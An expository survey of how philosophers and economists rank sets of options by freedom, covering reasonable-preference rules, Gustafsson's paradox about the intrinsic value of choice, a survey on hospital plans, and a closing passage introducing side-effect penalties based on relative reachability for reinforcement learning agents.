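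Losing an option can also change what people will want. Suppose Bob may prefer medicine or farming, and gives whichever he prefers a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 4. Before the government closes the medical schools, he has a 70% chance of preferring medicine. With both careers open, his expected utility is 10. With only farming, it is $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.8$, so the ban lowers it by 4.2. If he adapts until he has only a 10% chance of preferring medicine, farming alone is worth $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.4$. The loss falls to 0.6, so on Arrow's measure the change in his preferences makes up for most of what the ban took from him.

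Effective freedom does better, because {medicine, farming} still ranks above {farming} as long as a preference for medicine remains on the list. It fails only if we remove that preference once Bob has no chance of wanting medicine. We would have reason to remove it if the list describes what Bob may actually come to want, but not if the list describes what he could do if he wanted something else.

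### Where the possible preferences come from

Someone has to list the preferences a person may come to have. We could try to infer the list from how she ranks option sets, as Kreps did, but many lists fit the same ranking. Even if we had enough data to identify just one, it would only reproduce her own ranking of the sets, so we could not use it to show that she is mistaken about how much freedom she has, or that a repressive upbringing has made her undervalue some of her options.

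One could instead look at what other people want. Sher allows the preferences to come from a population rather than an individual. If a third of graduates become engineers when they can, that is some evidence that Jill might want to. But if her society considers engineering unsuitable for women, few women there may say they want it, and a survey would make the exclusion look nearly harmless. Using men's preferences, or those of women in another country, would avoid this problem, but we would have to explain why those people are the right comparison.

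Probabilities and utilities make the task harder, and Foster acknowledges that disagreement about them can be a drawback of Arrow's measure in practice. Effective freedom requires neither, but it is very sensitive to which preferences are on the list. Suppose that on one evening in fifty Kamala wants an equal mix of dancing and fighting, and likes y best. Effective freedom can no longer rank {w, z} above {x, y}, because {x, y} is better on those evenings. If y scores 5 on such an evening and the other films score 0, Arrow's measure hardly changes, at about 3.9 for {w, z} and 1.1 for {x, y}.

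We can keep the comparison without using probabilities only if we leave Kamala's rare mood off the list, and nothing about her determines how rare a mood must be before we may ignore it. Leaving off every improbable preference would also remove Ann's possible wish to criticise the government, which is much less likely than Kamala's wish for a balanced film. To include Ann's wish but exclude a prisoner's wish to burn, we need a test other than likelihood, such as whether a reasonable person could have the preference.

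## Preferences it would be reasonable to have

In 1982 Jones and Sugden proposed judging option sets by the preferences a reasonable person could have in the chooser's position. A reasonable person could want to criticise a government, whether or not Ann ever will, but could hardly want to be burned at the stake when a lethal injection is available.

The chooser's own preferences may not be among the reasonable ones. If no reasonable person would want to wear two hats at once, then by this test a ban on doing so doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, even that of a person who wants to.

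### Eligible options

Jones and Sugden call an option eligible if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else in the set. A choice is significant only if reasonable people could disagree about it. The idea comes partly from Mill's view that choosing develops a person's faculties. Choosing between a fresh apple and a rotten one takes no thought, so it can't develop them.

They combined this idea with the singleton axiom and arrived at three principles:

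1. All sets with one option offer equal freedom.
2. Adding an eligible option increases freedom.
3. Adding an option that is not eligible leaves freedom unchanged.

Jones and Sugden proved that these principles contradict each other whenever all reasonable people would rank two options the same way, as with the two apples. By the second principle, offering the fresh apple to someone who has only the rotten one increases their freedom, so {fresh, rotten} ranks above {rotten}. By the first, {rotten} ties with {fresh}. By the third, adding the rotten apple to {fresh} does not change the amount of freedom, so {fresh} ties with {fresh, rotten}. The two ties imply that {fresh, rotten} also ties with {rotten}, which contradicts the ranking from the second principle.

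Counting options avoids the contradiction because it violates the third principle. Foster's effective freedom, when its list consists of reasonable preferences, violates the first, because everyone with a preference on the list does better with the fresh apple than with the rotten one.

Sugden later gave a reason for doubting the second principle. Someone choosing between three equally tempting jobs may have to think hard. If an obviously better fourth job comes up, the decision becomes easy, so choosing from the larger set gives less exercise to the faculties Mill had in mind.

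### Counting the options reasonable people would choose

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, followed Jones and Sugden in using reasonable preferences, but built a counting rule from them. Let $M(A)$ contain every option in $A$ that is best in $A$ under at least one reasonable preference. Then

$$A \succsim B \iff |M(A)| \ge |M(B)|.$$

All sets with only one option offer equal freedom, as in Pattanaik and Xu's 1990 theorem, because the only option in a set is always the best one there. Options that no reasonable person would choose from the set don't count, so a prisoner who can already choose lethal injection gains no freedom from also being offered burning at the stake.

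The rule can give the wrong result when a very good option is added. Romero-Medina (1998), in *More On Preference and Freedom*, imagines a world with four options: life in prison, beheading, hanging and the electric chair. Every reasonable person would choose life in prison, but people who had to die might reasonably prefer any of the three methods. Suppose a prisoner can choose only between hanging and the electric chair. Each is best under some reasonable preference, so his set scores 2. If he is then also offered life in prison, that becomes the only option that is best under any reasonable preference. The score falls to 1, so the rule counts the offer as a loss of freedom.

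If the score measures how much thought a choice requires, this result is right, and it fits Sugden's point about the easy decision. But the score is not a credible measure of freedom. The prisoner can still choose to hang, so he can do everything he could do before, and the rule therefore contradicts set inclusion.

Pattanaik and Xu studied a second rule that avoids this. Before counting, it removes an option from one set if every reasonable person would find something better in the other set. When we compare {hanging, electric chair} with the set that also includes life in prison, the rule removes both methods of execution from the smaller set, which scores 0, while the larger set scores 1.

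### Essential options in the combined set

Puppe and Xu solve the problem by pooling the options of the two sets and asking which of them are essential in the pool. On the reading that matters here, an option is essential in a set when it is best there under some reasonable preference. If $E(A \cup B)$ contains the essential options in the pool, their rule is

$$A \succsim B \iff |E(A \cup B) \cap A| \ge |E(A \cup B) \cap B|.$$

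When the prisoner's two sets are pooled, life in prison is the only essential option, and only the larger set contains it, so the offer increases his freedom. The rule never contradicts set inclusion. It keeps the singleton axiom only when neither of two options is better under every reasonable preference, so the fresh apple alone now ranks above the rotten one alone. This restriction also avoids Jones and Sugden's contradiction.

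Pooling can also change the ranking of sets that share no options. The next example is an abstract one from Puppe and Xu, with place names added. Mia can go on holiday to Athens, Bergen or Cork, and Tom can go to Dublin or Essen. There are four reasonable preferences.

| Preference, best first | Mia's best | Tom's best | Best in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, Dublin, Essen, Bergen, Cork | Athens | Dublin | Athens |
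| Athens, Bergen, Cork, Essen, Dublin | Athens | Essen | Athens |
| Dublin, Cork, Bergen, Essen, Athens | Cork | Dublin | Dublin |
| Essen, Bergen, Athens, Cork, Dublin | Bergen | Essen | Essen |

If we count each set separately, Mia has three options that a reasonable person might choose and Tom has two, so she ranks as freer. If we pool the sets, Mia has one essential option and Tom has two, so Puppe and Xu's rule ranks Tom as freer. Bergen is Mia's best option under the last preference, but the rule doesn't count it because Essen, which she can't visit, is better. Neither ranking is compelling. Two of the preferences favour Mia's set and two favour Tom's, and effective freedom leaves the sets unranked.

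A more serious problem is that the pool changes with each comparison, so the rankings may not be transitive. Suppose every reasonable person prefers injection to burning, but may rank hanging first, second or last. A reasonable person could choose either option from {burning, hanging}, so {burning} and {hanging} tie. For the same reason, {hanging} and {injection} tie. But {injection} ranks above {burning}, because no reasonable person would choose burning when injection is available.

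Puppe and Xu use an example with six options to show that the rule's rankings can even form a cycle. Suppose the options are jobs, and every reasonable person would rather be a gardener than pack crates, sort parcels or stack shelves. Any preference that meets this condition is reasonable, so someone might prefer stacking shelves to the long hours of law or medicine, and reasonable people can disagree about whether gardening is better than either profession.

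- {packing, sorting, stacking} beats {law, medicine} by 3 to 2, because all five are essential in the pool.
- {law, medicine} beats {gardening} by 2 to 1.
- {gardening} beats {packing, sorting, stacking} by 1 to 0, because no reasonable person would choose any of the three over gardening.

Each of these results is defensible on its own, but together they form a cycle, so an agency that had to give people the freest of the three sets could not pick one. Pattanaik and Xu's second rule produces the same cycle.

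Puppe and Xu prove that their rule gives a consistent ranking only if the essential options in every set are those at the top of a single ordering. The ordering may contain ties, so it sorts the options into tiers. To compare two sets, we count the options each has in the highest tier that either reaches. One of Puppe and Xu's examples has two tiers, because the person can say whether each option is at least as good as the status quo but can't compare the options any further. If either set contains an option at least as good as the status quo, only such options count. Sen's three wonderful options then offer more freedom than any number of dismal ones.

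Puppe and Xu point out that the ordering need not be the person's own preference. For example, if every strict ordering is reasonable, all the options are in one tier and the rule becomes the counting rule, even if the person has a definite favourite. This answers the worry that consistency would bring back the best-option rule. But if there is more than one tier, someone must be able to place every option in a common order of quality, even though the reason for using many preferences was that reasonable people disagree about quality.

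These rules also don't solve the problem of near-identical options. Suppose no reasonable person cares about the colour of a car. On Jones and Sugden's definition, a blue car is not eligible for someone who already has a red one, since nobody would strictly prefer it. But Pattanaik and Xu, like Puppe and Xu, count options that tie for best. The red and blue cars therefore still count as two, and the commuter who has them still ranks equal in freedom with the one who has a train and a red car. Puppe and Xu say their rule ignores similarity mainly because of one of their axioms, under which inessential options can't affect how two sets compare.

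### Choosing from everything there is

Romero-Medina objects that Pattanaik and Xu's approach still gives more freedom to someone with three ways to die than to someone with two. No reasonable person would want any of them if life in prison were possible. In the same way, a slave with hundreds of escape plans to choose from could count as freer than her master. Romero-Medina therefore counts only the options that a reasonable person might pick from the universal set $X$, which contains every possible option, available or not:

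$$A \succsim B \iff |A \cap M(X)| \ge |B \cap M(X)|.$$

Any set that contains only methods of execution now scores 0. The ranking is complete and consistent, because each set has a fixed score, and it never ranks a set below one of its subsets. It violates the singleton axiom, as Romero-Medina thinks it should. If one person must read the telephone directory and another must read a book that a reasonable person might have chosen from all the books ever written, only the second has anything worth reading.

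However, a person's score now depends on options that person doesn't have. Romero-Medina gives the example of crossing the Atlantic in a fifteenth-century ship. Hardly any reasonable traveller would choose this while there are aeroplanes, even if some can't afford a ticket. If modern transport stopped because the world ran out of oil, sailing would become relevant again. So by this measure, somebody who could only ever sail would gain freedom when everybody else stopped flying. Romero-Medina accepts this, on the grounds that options we can't have shape our aspirations. Those aspirations may affect how free we feel, but it is odd to include them in a measure of how free we are.

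The rule also gives strange results when reasonable people agree. If all children want the same toy for Christmas, a shop that sells every other toy scores 0, the same as an empty shop. Romero-Medina calls such cases pathological, because a reasonable person may have any preference that is not contradictory or illogical, so complete agreement should be rare. But preferring the electric chair to life in prison is not contradictory either. If logic is the only test, every method of execution counts, which the rule was meant to prevent. Romero-Medina therefore needs a stricter standard for executions than for toys.

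Romero-Medina suggests breaking ties between sets by removing the top options from every reasonable preference and counting again until one set comes out ahead. His example is a country without a free press, where every reasonable reader wants a free newspaper but some selections of censored papers may still be better than others. He describes this as a compromised idea of freedom. In the prisoners' case, the procedure removes life in prison and then ranks three methods of execution above two, which is the result he set out to avoid.

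### Who counts as reasonable

All these rules start from a list of reasonable preferences. Costella divides the proposals for drawing up this list into substantive ones, which specify what makes a preference reasonable, and procedural ones, which derive reasonable preferences from the person's own values.

The most direct substantive approach applies an objective standard. This requires a theory of what people have good reason to want, and such theories are controversial. A believer may think a life of silent prayer is among the best a person could choose, while an atheist may think no well-informed person would choose it. They can agree about everything a novice is able to do and still disagree about how much freedom she would lose if the convents closed. For Van Hees and Wissenburg, this is again a moral dispute about options, even if both sides appeal to what reasonable people would want.

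One could avoid a theory of reasonable preferences by using the preferences people in the chooser's society actually have. The list is then a matter of fact, but someone still has to choose the society and decide how common a preference must be. If a preference counts only when at least 5% of the population share it, banning a minority's religious services that 3% attend reduces nobody's freedom, not even the worshippers'. If one person is enough, a ban on wearing two hats reduces the freedom of everyone in a town once a single person who likes wearing two hats moves there. Neither result seems to depend much on whether the preference is reasonable.

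Listing the preferences a person may later have raises a similar problem. Bob may come to prefer farming because the government closed the medical schools, and a girl brought up to obey may come to want only to obey. These predictions are accurate, but they don't show that the preferences are reasonable or that other preferences would be unreasonable. Van Hees and Wissenburg argue that measures based on possible future preferences, like those based on fixed or reasonable preferences, leave important conceptual problems unsolved.

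Jones and Sugden's own test puts a reasonable person in the chooser's objective position. This is attractive because it holds circumstances fixed and lets tastes vary. But it is often unclear which facts belong to the position. Suppose Jill may legally become an engineer, but any woman who does will face years of harassment. If the harassment is part of her position, perhaps no reasonable person there would choose engineering, and a law against women engineers would then not reduce her measured freedom. If we leave it out, engineering is eligible, but we are no longer describing the choice she faces. Because many people lack stable and coherent preferences, Sugden later proposed valuing opportunities by people's considered judgments about opportunity itself, but a measure built on those judgments could not be used to correct them.

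Costella describes a procedural account of reasonable preferences by the philosopher Constanze Binder. On this account, a person has several identities or deeper values, and there is a ranking of the options for each. Binder places one option at least as high as another only when all of these rankings do. This usually leaves some pairs of options unranked, and every consistent way of completing the ranking counts as a reasonable preference for that person.

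Bob, for example, values healing people and working outdoors. Medicine is better for healing, farming is better for being outdoors, and clerical work is worse than both in both respects. All his reasonable preferences therefore rank clerical work last, but they can rank medicine and farming in either order. Suppose, as before, that the government replaces medicine with clerical work. Under Puppe and Xu's rule, {doctor, farmer} has two essential options and {farmer, clerk} has one, so Bob has lost freedom. He has still lost freedom if he adapts by caring more about the outdoors, because the new weights don't change which preferences are reasonable for him. The same is true if he decides clerical work isn't so bad, provided his values still rank it last. The rules based on his preferences alone could not guarantee this result.

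Bob's case suggests that this approach captures his loss because his old preference for medicine still counts as reasonable. People often say instead that the approach excludes adaptive preferences as unreasonable. But preferring farming to medicine is not unreasonable, and many people whose options were never restricted have the same preference.

Binder's list can include preferences that Bob would never reach by weighing his values. A hospital gardener heals more people than a farmer but fewer than a doctor, and spends more time outdoors than a doctor but less than a farmer. Bob's values therefore don't rank the job below either of the others, and one of the reasonable preferences puts it first. Yet Bob might regard it as a poor compromise however he weighed the two values. To tell whether he could ever choose it, we would need to know how much the jobs differ on each value, as well as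 their order.

Costella objects that the method requires too much information. Bob would have to know how each of his values ranks every career. People often don't know this about themselves, and outsiders would find it even harder to learn. Her own test, based on self-expression, needs less information. Her objection is strong for a census of a whole population, but weaker when a court or a council wants to know whether one ban has taken away something that one group values, since it can ask the people affected.

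Costella's miniskirt example causes Binder's account more trouble. All the woman's values rank the miniskirt below the long dress, so on Binder's definition she has no reasonable preference for it, and a ban on miniskirts leaves her as free as before. An objective standard could handle this case, because a reasonable person could want to wear a miniskirt, but it would require the theory of good reasons that Binder's account was meant to make unnecessary.

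Costella objects to all the substantive accounts on the grounds that nobody has found a generally accepted definition of reasonableness. The objection has limited force, because a measure doesn't need agreement on every preference. People with very different theories of the good agree that an injection is preferable to burning. The disagreement matters when a comparison between two sets depends on a disputed preference, such as the wish to live in silent prayer, and many of the comparisons that governments care about depend on one.

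### How permissive the standard can be

Deciding what a reasonable person could want means judging which options are worthwhile, though this is a weaker judgment than deciding which are good. An official who sees no point in a religious rite can hardly deny that reasonable people take part in it. Using reasonable preferences therefore offers some protection against officials who merely dislike an option, but much less against those who can't imagine wanting it. Many officials who once enforced laws against homosexuality would have sincerely said that no reasonable person could want what the laws forbade.

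Treating every consistent preference as reasonable would prevent officials from leaving anybody's wishes off the list. But Pattanaik and Xu's two rules and Romero-Medina's rule would then reduce to the counting rule, as Puppe and Xu's does, and ten ways to die would again count as more freedom than three careers.

Under Puppe and Xu's rule, excluding even one preference that nobody would defend can make the ranking inconsistent. The inconsistent ranking of {burning}, {hanging} and {injection} came from a single judgment, that no reasonable person would prefer burning to injection, with every other preference allowed. To restore consistency, we would have to place hanging in a tier as well, level with one of the two or above, below or between them, and do the same for every other option.

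Effective freedom can use the same judgment without this difficulty, because it can leave some pairs unranked. For the three methods, the judgment about burning lets it rank 16 of the 21 pairs of sets, four more than set inclusion. The gain shrinks as the number of options grows. With ten options and one such judgment, effective freedom ranks about 13% of pairs, two percentage points more than inclusion. Ranking most of the remaining pairs without counting requires saying much more about what reasonable people could want.

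## Whether having a choice is valuable in itself

If officials can't agree which preferences are reasonable, they could try to give people more freedom of every kind, without asking which options are worth having. That policy makes sense only if freedom is good regardless of what people are free to do. Carter thinks it is, and calls this freedom's non-specific value, so he thinks we should care how much freedom people have in total.

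Money has non-specific value. Someone with a £100 bookshop voucher knows what it is good for, while someone with £100 in cash may have no idea what she will buy and still have good reason to want more cash. Cash is only a means to other things, so something can have non-specific value without being valuable for its own sake. Carter argues that freedom is valuable both as a means and as part of other good things.

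### Ignorance, progress and agency

One argument is that people can't predict which of their options will turn out to matter, so they have reason to want more options without being able to say which ones. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended liberty in a similar way. The argument also applies to the progress of a whole society. Suppose that one of a hundred untried ways of growing wheat is much better than the usual one, but nobody knows which. If farmers are allowed to try ten of them, the chance that the better one is among them is 10%. If they are allowed to try fifty, the chance is 50%. The number of permitted methods therefore matters a great deal, even though no single method deserves more protection than another.

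This is a good defence of counting options, but only while people know nothing about them. If agronomists can rule out sixty of the hundred methods, permission to try those sixty is worthless, and we should count only the other forty.

Carter also connects freedom with agency, autonomy and self-respect. Freedom is then part of these goods rather than a means to them. Someone whose parents and employers have made all her decisions has not led a life of her own, even if everything went well. This argument doesn't depend on ignorance, but it is unclear how much freedom it supports. A person probably needs a fair range of options to direct her own life, but a twenty-first brand of detergent won't give her more control over it. Agency might therefore justify counting options only up to some ceiling, as several of Foster's rankings do.

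Some philosophers deny that the total amount of freedom matters. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that people have a right to certain liberties because attacks on those liberties injure or demean them, not because they have a right to liberty as such. Will Kymlicka thinks we should ask which particular liberties serve people's essential interests, and that talking about amounts of freedom adds nothing. On this view, once we have explained why Albania's ban on religion was bad, we gain nothing by adding up everything else Albanians could do.

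Carter agrees that if we measured freedom by the value of each particular liberty, the total would only repeat what we already knew about those liberties. But he objects that Dworkin and Kymlicka consider only measures of that kind, whereas his own measure of physically possible action would give new information. He is right, but new information is not always worth having, and whether this total is worth knowing depends on the arguments from ignorance, progress and agency.

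Pellegrino argues that freedom has no value apart from the actions people are free to perform, and only enables those actions to have value. In an example of Sen's, two people are starving, one because she has no food and the other because she is fasting for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second is in a better situation, because she could have eaten. For Pellegrino, the good thing would be the fast, which has value as an act of devotion only if she is free to eat. Her freedom adds no further value. This is plausible for fasting, which would lose its point under compulsion, but other activities lose less. If a woman reads a play under orders and enjoys it as much as she would have by choice, there is little to regret on Pellegrino's account, whereas Carter can say that her lack of freedom is itself a loss.

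### Gustafsson's paradox

In the arguments from ignorance and progress, freedom is valuable as a means. Many liberals also hold that freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable. On this view, choosing to buy insurance is better than being required to buy it, even for someone who would have bought it anyway. Gustafsson (2019) argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that this belief leads to a contradiction.

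Gustafsson's example has three options: buying insurance (b), skipping it (s) and getting it free (f). A rational person could prefer buying to skipping because it reduces risk, or prefer skipping because it saves money. But every rational person prefers free insurance to both. He argues that if freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable, its value should meet five conditions. "Better" and "worse" refer here only to that intrinsic value.

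1. Value of rational diversity: if a rational person could prefer x to y, and could also prefer y to x, then {x, y} offers better freedom of choice than {x}.
2. Insignificance of dominated options: new options do not improve freedom of choice if every rational person would prefer some option already in the set to all of them.
3. Harmlessness of expansions: new options never make freedom of choice worse.
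4. Parity of no-choice situations: no set with one option offers better freedom of choice than another set with one option.
5. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

Each of these is plausible, but together they are inconsistent. Let $A \succsim B$ mean that A offers freedom of choice at least as good as B does.

1. By the harmlessness of expansions, $\{b,s,f\} \succsim \{f\}$. Buying and skipping are both worse than free insurance, so by the insignificance of dominated options they add no value. Hence $\{b,s,f\} \sim \{f\}$.
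2. By the harmlessness of expansions again, $\{b,s,f\} \succsim \{b,s\}$.
3. By the value of rational diversity, $\{b,s\} \succ \{b\}$.
4. By transitivity, $\{f\} \succ \{b\}$.
5. By the parity of no-choice situations, {f} is not better than {b}, which contradicts step 4.

Jones and Sugden's earlier contradiction needed only two options, such as a fresh apple and a rotten one, but it relied on a stronger principle. They illustrate it with a prisoner whose guards used to lock his cell at night but now leave it open and shoot anyone who comes out. The principle implies that {stay, get shot} offers a more valuable choice than {get shot}, because a reasonable person would want to stay. Gustafsson thinks a defender of intrinsic value could deny this, since the prisoner gains a better outcome rather than a choice worth having. The value of rational diversity does not apply to the prisoner, because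 no rational person would prefer to get shot.

Gustafsson concludes that, of the five conditions, we should give up the value of rational diversity. Only this condition implies any difference in value between sets of options, so without it we can say that no freedom of choice has intrinsic value. Anyone who keeps it must reject another condition. Several rankings from the earlier literature violate just one of the five, if we read each as a ranking of intrinsic value and use the preferences that a rational person could have.

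| Condition given up | Ranking that meets the other four | Consequence for insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of rational diversity | Universal indifference | A choice between buying and skipping is worth no more than having to buy |
| Insignificance of dominated options | Counting rule | Free insurance is worth more with two pointless alternatives |
| Harmlessness of expansions | Counting the options that are best in the set under some reasonable preference | An offer of free insurance makes the choice less valuable |
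| Parity of no-choice situations | Effective freedom | Having to take free insurance is better freedom of choice than having to buy it |

Giving up transitivity would also avoid the contradiction, but it has a serious drawback. An agency could start with someone who must buy insurance, let her skip it (an improvement), add free insurance (no loss), remove the other two options (a tie), and then replace the free insurance with insurance she must buy (another tie). She would be back where she started, and the agency could repeat these steps and report an improvement each time.

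### What a defender of intrinsic value could give up

Thomas Hurka rejects the claim that dominated options are insignificant. He holds that agency consists in making a difference to the world, and that a person with ten options rather than one can reject nine as well as choose one. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employer who lets an employee keep her salary or take any lower one. She can now refuse many pay cuts, but it is hard to see anything good about that.

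Gustafsson also has a more general argument, which Cote retells with oranges. Someone with one orange gets two more that differ from it in no way a rational person would care about. Gustafsson thinks this adds no intrinsic value to her freedom of choice. Then one of the new oranges rots and the other dries out, which can hardly add any value either. She now has two more options than she started with, both dominated by the first orange, and her freedom of choice has no more intrinsic value.

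Cote disputes both steps. He thinks it is good in itself that free people are responsible for how their lives go. Even with three identical oranges, a person is responsible for which one she eats, and that responsibility has a tiny value. If two of them go bad, more depends on her choice, so she is responsible for more. He adds that people do make irrational choices and may take pride in avoiding them. This argument works better for insurance than for fruit, since few people would say that their freedom had become more valuable because two of their oranges had gone bad.

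Cote gives a formula for the intrinsic value of the freedom that a set offers:

$$V(A) = (D(A)-1)\sum_{x \in A} v(x).$$

$D(A)$ measures how varied the options are and equals 1 for a single option, so a set without choice has no value. $v(x)$ runs from 0 to 1, and depends on how often a person would still be responsible for what she does if $x$ were her alternative. If someone betrays a friend because the only alternative is death, we usually excuse her, so death scores low. Suppose all three insurance options score 1, and variety is 1.5 for {b, s} and 2 for all three. Then {b, s} has a value of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and the full set has a value of $1 \times 3 = 3$. For a prisoner choosing between injection and burning, with scores of 0.05 each and a variety of 1.1, the value is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The second way to die still adds value, but so little that the result is easier to accept.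 To use the formula, we have to judge which differences matter and which alternatives are bad enough to excuse people.

Cote also points out that many economists and philosophers follow Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational just because of what is preferred. If they are right, a rational person could prefer paying for insurance to getting it free, and the paradox cannot arise. Gustafsson answers that people who hold this view can't explain why adding a second car, identical to the first except for a defective gearbox, would not make someone's freedom more valuable.

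One could instead reject the harmlessness of expansions, because free insurance makes a difficult decision trivial. Gustafsson considers a case where free insurance is only slightly better than whatever a person would otherwise have chosen, but rational people disagree strongly about whether to buy insurance or skip it. On this view, the offer would destroy a valuable choice in return for a tiny benefit and leave people worse off overall, which a liberal could hardly accept.

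Sen's reason for rejecting parity is more attractive. He imagines being made to read *Cymbeline*, which he would have chosen anyway, or being made to read the reminiscences of a matinee idol, which he would not. He thinks it absurd to say he is equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson replies that neither case contains any choice, so the two can't differ in the value of their freedom of choice. He says Sen must mean a wider freedom to live as one would choose. Gustafsson once measured freedom of choice by expected compromise, which ranks some single options above others, but he no longer finds the idea behind that measure plausible.

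Kramer objects that no set has only one option, because anyone who can do something can also refrain from doing it. Gustafsson avoids this objection by counting whatever happens to a person as an option, even if she has no say in it.

Someone who values the wider freedom that Sen describes probably gives up least by rejecting parity. The paradox would then count against the intrinsic value of choice but not of freedom. Someone who values choosing itself has to reject the condition that dominated options are insignificant. Carter's measure also violates this condition whenever a pointless option extends what a person can physically do.

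Jones and Sugden thought their own contradiction arose because people value choice both for serving many different preferences and for requiring a significant decision. Gustafsson answers that the conditions should hold for the overall intrinsic value of choice, which includes both kinds of value. But they need not hold for this overall value, because free insurance serves everyone's preferences better than insurance one has to pay for. If that advantage is included, the totals for {f} and {b} can differ.

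In an earlier paper, *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, Nicolas Gravel examines Sen's suggestion that we use preferences to supplement a ranking by freedom. Suppose we rank sets by inclusion where we can, and otherwise by their best option. Jill now likes engineering and medicine equally. {Engineering, law} ranks above {engineering} because it contains it, but {medicine} ties with both, so the ranking is not transitive. Gravel proves that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with every ranking by freedom among the sets in question, in which case freedom has no independent effect on the result. Without that assumption, only the strict rankings are sure to be transitive. The quality-first rule avoids the problem in Jill's case by counting options, so it ranks {engineering, law} above both {engineering} and {medicine}.

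If freedom of choice has intrinsic value, it can sometimes outweigh a better outcome. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c might be better off choosing between b and c than just getting a. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought this absurd, while Hurka and Cote accept it. Ferreira and colleagues presented the public with choices like this in their survey about hospitals.

### How respondents judged freedom and welfare

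Respondents saw 15 pairs of plans, each with at most three hospitals. The plans were for otherwise identical patients who needed minor surgery and four days in hospital. Respondents compared the patients' freedom, compared the plans as a whole, and said which hospital was best. The researchers call the comparison of whole plans a judgment of welfare.

To find out how people were judging the plans, Ferreira and colleagues compared their answers with the predictions of 23 ranking rules. For each rule, they supposed that a respondent follows it with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the three possible answers at random. If $m$ of her 15 answers match the rule, the probability of her answers is

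$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon\right)^{m}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon\right)^{15-m}.$$

For each rule, they chose the value of $\varepsilon$ that best fit a respondent's answers, then assigned her to the rule that made those answers most probable. A respondent who agrees with the counting rule in 14 of 15 comparisons has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, which was the average for respondents assigned to that rule.

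| Kind of rule | Judgments of freedom | Judgments of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options comes first | 68% | 16% |
| Best option comes first | 11% | 37% |
| Possible or reasonable preferences | 3% | 16% |
| Other rules | 18% | 31% |

Respondents agreed much more about freedom than about welfare. The most common rule for judging freedom was plain counting, with 38% of respondents. The most common rule for welfare was the best-option rule, with only 14%, and the rules fitted the welfare answers less well. Size-based rules were the most common for judging freedom in all ten countries, ranging from 57% of respondents in China and Japan to 81% in Portugal, after adjusting for differences such as age and education.

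Similarity between the hospitals made little difference to respondents' answers. About 73% said that a third hospital added freedom when its scores were nearly the same as those of the other two, and 75% said so when its scores were clearly different. This is some evidence that measures of variety don't match how people ordinarily use the word "freedom", although hospitals with similar scores still differ in location and staff.

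### How many respondents valued freedom for its own sake

According to Ferreira and colleagues, a respondent reveals that she values freedom for its own sake when she thinks one plan offers more freedom and the other plan's best hospital is at least as good as the freer plan's, but still calls the freer plan better overall. The average respondent faced about seven cases in which she could reveal this, and did so in 48% of them. Of the respondents who faced any such case, 85% did so at least once.

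The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose somebody attaches no intrinsic value to freedom but answers three questions in ten at random, roughly the average error rate for judgments of welfare. She would pick the freer plan by accident in about 10% of cases, and would have an even chance of doing so at least once in seven cases. The 48% figure is much better evidence, since errors of this size can't explain it.

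Some respondents even made the trade that Gerald Dworkin thought absurd. Respondents preferred the freer plan in 27% of the cases where they considered the other plan's best hospital strictly better, and a third of those who faced such a case did so at least once.

The researchers argue that a wish for flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because people also valued extra hospitals that were worse in every respect than one already on the plan. In the most extreme case, the extra hospital scored 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, and nearly half of the relevant answers still counted as revealing intrinsic value. However, the definition of intrinsic value also covers people who thought the smaller plan was freer. About 1,660 respondents met the definition in this comparison, but only about 1,200 respondents in total called the larger plan better. So at least 450 of the 1,660 must have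 said that the plan without the bad hospital was both freer and better. They may have been using "freedom" to mean a good plan.

When all respondents were asked about the plans themselves, 41% said that adding a hospital slightly worse than the other two on both scores made the plan better. This fell to 36% for a hospital scoring 60% on both, and to 25% for the very bad one, which slightly more people (28%) thought made the plan worse. So a large minority agree with Hurka that dominated options can be worth having, while most people, like Gustafsson, see no improvement. Even these answers are only indirect evidence about intrinsic value, because a respondent might think that the extra freedom was good in itself but that the patient could choose badly.

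Respondents were also judging plans for other people, at no cost to themselves. In an earlier laboratory experiment on consumption by two of the researchers, subjects valued a menu less than their favourite option on it, perhaps because they feared making a mistake. Ferreira and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of which policies people favour, and leave open how much anyone would pay for more freedom of their own.

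The survey is useful evidence for a health service deciding whether to offer patients a choice of three hospitals instead of one. Many people would welcome the change, and call it an increase in freedom, even if most patients went to the same hospital as before. But the survey can't settle whether counting options is the correct measure of freedom. Sen could accept all its figures and still argue that people who count awful options have overlooked why freedom matters. A larger survey couldn't resolve Gustafsson's paradox either, because even if most people accepted all five of his conditions, at least one would have to be false.

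## Instructing an AI system to keep options open

Since 2018, AI researchers have included measures of available options in the objectives of AI systems. They don't know everything people will want later, so they hope to stop the systems from closing off too many options.

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or robot) learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. The reward usually leaves out most of what people care about. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a room as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path and no penalty for breaking it. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would then need one for everything else the agent might damage. The paper instead proposes a single penalty for making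 states of the world harder to reach.

### Relative reachability

A state is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, 0 if it can never get there, and between 0 and 1 if getting there takes time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90.

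The penalty compares the agent's current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the states, the penalty is the average loss of reachability:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

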